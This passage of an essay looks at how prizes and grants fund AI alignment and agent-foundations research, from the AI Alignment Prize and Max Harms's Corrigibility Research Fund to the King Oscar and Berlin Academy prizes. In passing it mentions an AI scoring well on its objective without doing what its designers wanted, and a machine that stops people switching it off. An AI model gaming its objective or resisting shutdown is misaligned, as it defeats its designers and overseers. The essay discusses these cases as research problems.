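The organisers planned to spend $5,000 on the first round but tripled this because they got far more good work than they had hoped for (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). The first prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant for a blog post about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, all of which can be illustrated with basketball. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a room probably isn't the best player, because other things matter too. At the extreme,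 height stops helping, as the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. Someone who takes up basketball in order to grow has cause and effect the wrong way round. And if a coach picks players by the height they report, some of them will lie.

The judges awarded Garrabrant a prize for work that solved no problem anyone had set. People already worried that an AI system would find ways to score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and Garrabrant replaced that worry with four clearer ones. This kind of clarification is called deconfusion. The judges also gave $2,000 to an entrant whose overall proposal they didn't much like, because they found the philosophical ideas that came with it intriguing.

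In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a long, rigorous paper on how learning agents can come to have the wrong goals. The smallest prize, $1,000, went to Alex Zhu, whose posts they praised for framing several problems well. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev divided $10,000 between two people. Vanessa Kosoy won first prize for a research agenda that explains which mathematical questions about learning she wants to answer and why. Her prize paid for something very like a list, even though lists and prizes share the same defect according to the argument against them.

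The fourth round went further in this direction by paying people to point out questions that others had missed. The judges, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, awarded one of two first prizes of $7,500 to Demski and Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, which consists largely of puzzles the two can't solve. They gave one of the second prizes, $2,500, to Wei Dai for two posts, one of them called *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

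Alexander Turner's two prizes show the benefit of leaving the question open. His posts from the third round were about whitelisting, in which programmers list the kinds of change a robot may cause and the robot avoids causing any others. Demski had pointed out that such a robot might be clingy, meaning that it would also try to stop other people from changing things. Turner worked out a fix, then won the other first prize in the fourth round for a different approach. His new measure is how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a range of goals it might have had, compared with doing nothing. In the warehouse with the crates, a robot would no longer treat every moved crate alike, because some moves close off more possibilities than others. If the sponsor had offered a prize for the best whitelist, Turner would have had a reason to keep improving the list.

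### Why it ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize after the fourth round because participation had been falling. The fall was probably a bit smaller than it looks in the table, because they counted entries in the first two rounds but participants in the third, and allowed only one entry per person in the fourth. But it was still large, even though the total prize money had gone up.

One commenter under *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* suggests that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research entered early on, then gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. The commenter had felt the same in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motive. Another commenter thought AI safety camps, where beginners work on a project together, were a significantly better use of money.

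Someone who worked on the LessWrong site noticed that none of the winners seemed to have a full-time job outside alignment, unless they had financial support that left them free to work on it. He hadn't entered because he expected to need about a month to write anything that could win. Turner was at least a partial exception. He had thought about whitelisting for five to ten hours a week, on walks, in the shower and in boring classes, while researching molecule design and finishing his coursework.

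The evidence that this prize caused some of the work is better than the evidence for the shutdown contest. Garrabrant said that the post on Goodhart's law had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Writing it also got him to start writing in public, which led to the posts that won in the second round. The prize led one reader to put effort into alignment for the first time. The reader was confident that the money wasn't the reason, and guessed that it was the message that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.

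A commenter objected that Everitt and Hutter's paper ran to 67 pages and had plainly been under way before the contest, so the prize couldn't have caused it. The prize's funder replied that he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money. If he paid only for work that wouldn't otherwise exist, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had prompted the work. That is a good reason not to write such a rule, but without one the sponsor will sometimes pay for work it would have got for nothing.

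### The Corrigibility Research Fund

In 2026 Max Harms began running a fund that takes the funder's view much further. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he promises at least $200,000 for the year, roughly half in ordinary grants and half in retroactive prizes. Nobody has to enter for a prize, because Harms looks for good work himself and invites suggestions. The work can be theory, experiment, or a clear summary of others' research, as long as it advances people's understanding of corrigibility.

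Harms says he relies so much on prizes because he can judge finished work more reliably than a plan, researchers don't have to spend time on applications, and a prize publicly honours the people who did the work. He also thinks prizes sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people will think about the subject in case they have an idea that could win.

Harms gave $27,000 to six researchers in July. On 30 September, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced another $48,000 in awards, which brought the number of winners to about two dozen, in roughly a dozen teams. Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. The first prize on the September list, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson, whose method turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version of it. The literature had no precisely specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with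 the alternatives, and Hudson started from that gap. Harms considers Hudson's work perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though he doesn't regard any of the year's publications as a huge leap.

So the money went to an answer, although Hudson had to define corrigibility to give it. Harms's offers to his critics are better evidence against the premise. He has set aside some of the prize money for one of them. A commenter under the announcement argued that research on corrigibility does more harm than good, because a superintelligent system that accepts correction would hand enormous power to whoever is entitled to correct it. Harms disagreed, but replied that he could see himself rewarding an equally good argument for that conclusion. None of the winners of the shutdown contest had argued that shutdown was the wrong thing to ask about, whereas Harms is willing to pay for that kind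 of objection to the fund's whole subject.

Prizes like these can't have caused the work they reward. Hudson's paper came out in 2025, before the fund existed. Harms hopes that regular, predictable and large awards will lead people to work toward them in later years, but he can't guarantee that the fund will last that long, and researchers who doubt that it will have little reason to change their plans.

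He also deliberately passed over some of the most important people in the subject, including Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong. This was sensible because he had a modest sum and wanted to help people who weren't yet established. But Soares and Fallenstein helped to state the shutdown problem, and Armstrong proposed the correction that researchers have argued about since. It can take ten years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and the people who asked it may no longer need the money by then.

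### Poincaré and Kant

In 1885 the mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler announced a prize that King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway would award for his sixtieth birthday, in January 1889. Mittag-Leffler judged it with Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite. One of their four questions was about any number of bodies that attract each other according to Newton's law and never collide. They wanted infinite series that would give every body's position at all times. The judges could also give the prize for other important work if nobody answered one of the four questions well enough, and about half of the twelve entrants chose their own topics.

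Henri Poincaré won without solving the problem. He concentrated on three bodies, one of them too light to affect the other two, and developed new ways of studying how such a system behaves over long periods. Weierstrass admitted that the solution was incomplete, but expected the work to open a new era in celestial mechanics.

Then Poincaré found a serious mistake in it. Some paths of the light body approach a repeating orbit as time runs forward, and others approach it as time runs backward. Poincaré had thought that these two families of paths joined up and so confined the motion, but they cross repeatedly in a tangle too complicated to draw. Mittag-Leffler recalled the copies he had sent out, and Poincaré paid for the reprinting, which cost more than he had won. The corrected version contains the first description of what is now called chaos.

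Karl Sundman found series of the required kind for three bodies in 1912. They converge too slowly to be useful for calculating the bodies' positions, and they reveal very little about how the bodies behave. If the judges had insisted on their original question, they would have had to withhold the prize from Poincaré, and a quarter of a century later they would have had a good case for giving it to Sundman. The discretion they had kept was very valuable. However, the three judges approved a memoir with a fundamental error, and the discovery that people now value most wasn't in the version they chose.

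The Berlin Academy's prize for 1763 was closer to agent foundations, because the entrants had no agreed method. The Academy asked whether metaphysical truths, especially the first principles of theology and morality, can have the same kind of certainty as those of geometry and, if not, what kind they have. Immanuel Kant came second to Moses Mendelssohn, who argued that metaphysics can be as certain as geometry but is harder to grasp.

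Kant objected to philosophers copying the mathematicians. Mathematicians can begin with a definition because the definition creates the concept. For example, they can define a cone as the shape made by rotating a right-angled triangle about one of its shorter sides. Philosophers start with a concept that everybody already has in a confused form, like time, and have to analyse it. If they reach a definition, it comes near the end. Altair's attempt to define optimisation in a way that fits the ball and the bottle cap is the philosopher's kind of task.

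The Academy had fixed its question, but the question was about how to do philosophy and was broad enough for Kant to challenge the comparison behind it. The Academy praised his essay highly and printed it alongside Mendelssohn's, but gave the prize to Mendelssohn's, which was closer to the school that then dominated German philosophy. A sponsor who asks a broad question can get people to examine the concepts, but the judges still have to decide who did it best.

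### What it costs to rely on judges

The Academy of Dijon made a stranger choice for its 1754 prize, which asked about the origin of inequality. Its judges didn't finish reading Jean-Jacques Rousseau's entry, partly because it was so long, and gave the prize to a clergyman whom hardly anybody reads today. The academy had made Rousseau famous four years earlier by giving him a prize for arguing that the arts and sciences had corrupted morals.

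When there is no fixed question, the judges' taste largely determines what wins. Harms says that the awards reflect only his own perspective, and asks people not to take the exact sums too seriously. His fund sets no question, but it does have restrictions. He is unlikely to pay for theory that would strike someone like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as too esoteric, or for ideas that can't be combined with current machine learning. Because Harms works at MIRI, he won't give money to anyone else there, however good their work is. These are reasonable policies for someone who wants to influence the systems that companies build, but they exclude a good deal of agent foundations.

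Entrants also have trouble knowing what will win. In 2022 Rethink Priorities looked into an alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more. It recommended that participants know what a winning entry requires, not just that five particular researchers would have to like it. Even Garrabrant, who had won the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, couldn't decide which of four posts to submit to the second. He ranked them by how important he thought their insights were, and the order was exactly the reverse of their ranking by readers' votes. He wondered whether important ideas need more explanation, whether he was bored with his older ideas, or whether it was chance. He asked the judges to choose, and they accepted all four.

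The organisers reduced this uncertainty by sending comments to people who entered early. Comments help someone who already has an idea to present it better, but are less help to someone wondering whether a year's work on an unfashionable question will appeal to the judges.

The winners also tended to be people the judges already knew about. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner between them won eight of the 17 awards in the AI Alignment Prize, one of which Garrabrant shared with Demski. In the first round, four of the six winners worked at MIRI or at the Foundational Research Institute, another small research organisation, and they took $11,000 of the $15,000. This doesn't prove favouritism, since people who work on a subject full time should be better at it than others. But in a field with rival schools, it is hard to tell whether a judge is rewarding work because it is good or because it is familiar.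 Anonymity wouldn't solve this. Entrants for King Oscar's prize had to use a motto instead of their names, but Mittag-Leffler knew Poincaré's work well, and Poincaré sent him a signed letter anyway.

A prize protects outsiders better when it fixes the question in advance. If a stranger had sent Wentworth and Lorell a computer-checked proof, they would have had to accept it whatever they thought of the stranger's ideas. An outsider who proposes a new question has no comparable way to make a judge accept that it is a good one.

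An open invitation also attracts questions that are easy to ask. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, says he thinks people who ask "what even is alignment?" are often picking the easiest assumption to question so that they don't have to listen to what others have learned. He also warns newcomers to notice when they are hoping an idea is good because it will bring them recognition or funding. A prize for new questions strengthens that hope, but the best questions often come from people willing to give up their own ideas.

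### Problems that are hard to explain

Sponsors who still fix the question in advance have to describe the problem to strangers, convince them that it matters, and tell them what would count as a solution. That is easy if the problem is factoring a large number, but hard if it is whatever is wrong with current ideas about choice. If the most important problems in a field are also the hardest to explain, target prizes will mostly go to less important ones.

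Benson-Tilsen thinks this is the situation in alignment. He says the most important problems tend to be "illegible", and so attract less funding and fewer jobs and collaborators. In his view, the field has failed to state its problems well or choose between them, so newcomers will have to work them out for themselves instead of finding them in a list. This is advice from about ten years' experience, and he says he offers no evidence for it. Not every important problem is illegible, since anyone can understand why a machine that prevents people from switching it off would be dangerous.

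But sponsors have reasons to prefer problems that are easy to explain. Rethink Priorities heard that past AI safety prizes drew more participants when their topics were part of mainstream research. It took this as a reason to wait until a well-cited paper has formalised a topic before putting a very large prize on it. By then, somebody has usually found the question already. Rethink Priorities also thought the format would probably suit engineering problems better than alignment theory, because with successful prizes it has often been clear when someone has won.

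The study found that the main obstacle to a billion-dollar prize was the lack of a question worth that much. Its author, who spent about 16 hours on the study, guessed that a reasonably successful contest would attract 175,000 hours of research. With a prize of $1 billion, that comes to about $5,700 an hour. The price would be fine if the question were worth a billion dollars, but someone has to establish that first. The study also cites an estimate that zero to five people were seriously comparing the research agendas in alignment, and that most of the existing work either avoided the hardest part of the problem or made no sense to outsiders.

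Dropping the fixed question helps with this only in part, because the judges still have to understand what they receive. Suppose a researcher can spend a few months either proving a theorem about a familiar model or trying to clarify a confused concept, and hopes for a retroactive prize of $10,000. The theorem will work out with probability 0.6, and judges will then recognise its value with probability 0.9. The attempt to clarify the concept will succeed with probability 0.2, and judges will then see its value soon enough with probability 0.25. The expected winnings are

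0.6 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $5,400 for the theorem, and

0.2 × 0.25 × $10,000 = $500 for the concept.

Now suppose a clear concept would be worth ten times as much to the field as the theorem. Work on the concept then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2 theorems, against 0.6 for work on the theorem. The field's expected gain is more than three times as large from work on the concept, but someone who wanted the money would choose the theorem. The judges would have to pay $108,000 for a clear concept to make the two equally attractive. These numbers are invented, but any prize will favour work whose value people can see quickly.

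Judges can reduce this bias by waiting. If they had ten years to notice that the concept was useful, the probability of 0.25 would presumably rise a lot. Harms intends to reward older work too if his fund continues, and will let the same work win more than once. He also likes the idea of investors supporting a researcher now in return for part of any later prize, because hardly anyone can work unpaid for ten years in the hope of winning one.

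A prize can also reward the kinds of contribution that judges usually overlook. In 2018 Christiano paid for criticisms of his own approach to alignment. He gave $3,000 for a short comment on why one step was likely to be harder than people might think, and said the process had helped clarify his thinking. Under similar terms, Gillen and Harwood could have expected payment for finding the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof.

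### Whether grants do better

One advantage of a grant over a prize is that the money comes first, so people can live on it while they are still confused. Harwood had a grant when he and Gillen found the flaw, and nobody had asked him to look for flaws. A prize that might arrive later is not much help to someone without savings, as the person at LessWrong who needed a month for an entry found.

But grants depend on judgement even more than open prizes do, because the grantmaker sees only a plan. Harms received more than 100 applications for the first round, asking for about $2.5 million, and funded eight for a total of $132,000. He thinks he often learns more from who applicants are than from their applications, and worries that this gives well-known people more than their share. He also counted it against applicants if an AI model had obviously written their text, although he knew this could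 hurt brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application. He tried to correct for all this by favouring newcomers who had already shown interest in the subject. Several of his grantees were little known, but some had been in touch with him for months.

Larger grant programmes also have trouble evaluating proposals. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme, reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The programme turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. Retroactive prizes are easier to judge, since a judge can read the finished paper and see whether other people are using it, and nobody can win with an impressive promise.

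Grants also favour problems that are easy to explain, because applicants have to say what they will do, and it's hard to describe a concept you don't have yet. Harms considers philosophical insight one of the most valuable contributions a researcher can make to corrigibility at this stage, and thinks mathematics is extremely useful for testing intuitions about it. Although his invitation allowed conceptual work, almost nobody proposed philosophical or mathematical work. One of his eight grants, for $20,000, supports an attempt to formalise corrigibility, and most of the others are for training, testing or probing AI models.

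A grantmaker can talk to applicants. Harms more or less rejected several early proposals, discussed them with the applicants, and later funded much better versions. One applicant wanted to study what happens when people try to make a model more corrigible by adjusting its internal activity, and the two of them refined the plan to focus more directly on corrigibility. This is a modest way to improve a question, but it happens before anyone works for months on the wrong one, whereas a prize judge usually sees the work only afterwards.

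Harms offers both grants and prizes, hoping that people will start with a grant and win a prize if the work turns out well. Hudson has now received a $20,000 grant for a new research group in addition to the prize. Combining the two is sensible because the grantmaker has to guess how the work will turn out, and the prize can correct that guess once there are results to judge. But when the same person awards both, a researcher whose question doesn't appeal to that person misses out on both.

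### What is left of the third premise

Prizes can reward work other than answers to questions fixed beforehand. Mowshowitz and Slepnev paid for a better way to classify the forms of Goodhart's law, a research agenda, and a description of neglected problems. King Oscar's judges did set a question, but they awarded Poincaré the prize for work more valuable than its answer.

The claim is still roughly true of target prizes. Someone who offers one pays for a new question or concept only if people can't reach the answer without it. The Entscheidungsproblem required such an advance but the tiling problem did not, and AI models that can prove theorems without new concepts will probably make problems that require one rarer.

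Open contests and retroactive prizes can reward a new question, but only once the judges can see that it's a good one. The sponsor's choice of judges matters a great deal in agent foundations, because the field lacks the shared standards that would let many people make that judgement. A sponsor who doesn't know what to ask can reasonably use such a prize, but has to know whose judgement to trust, and should expect researchers from other schools to disagree with the choice.
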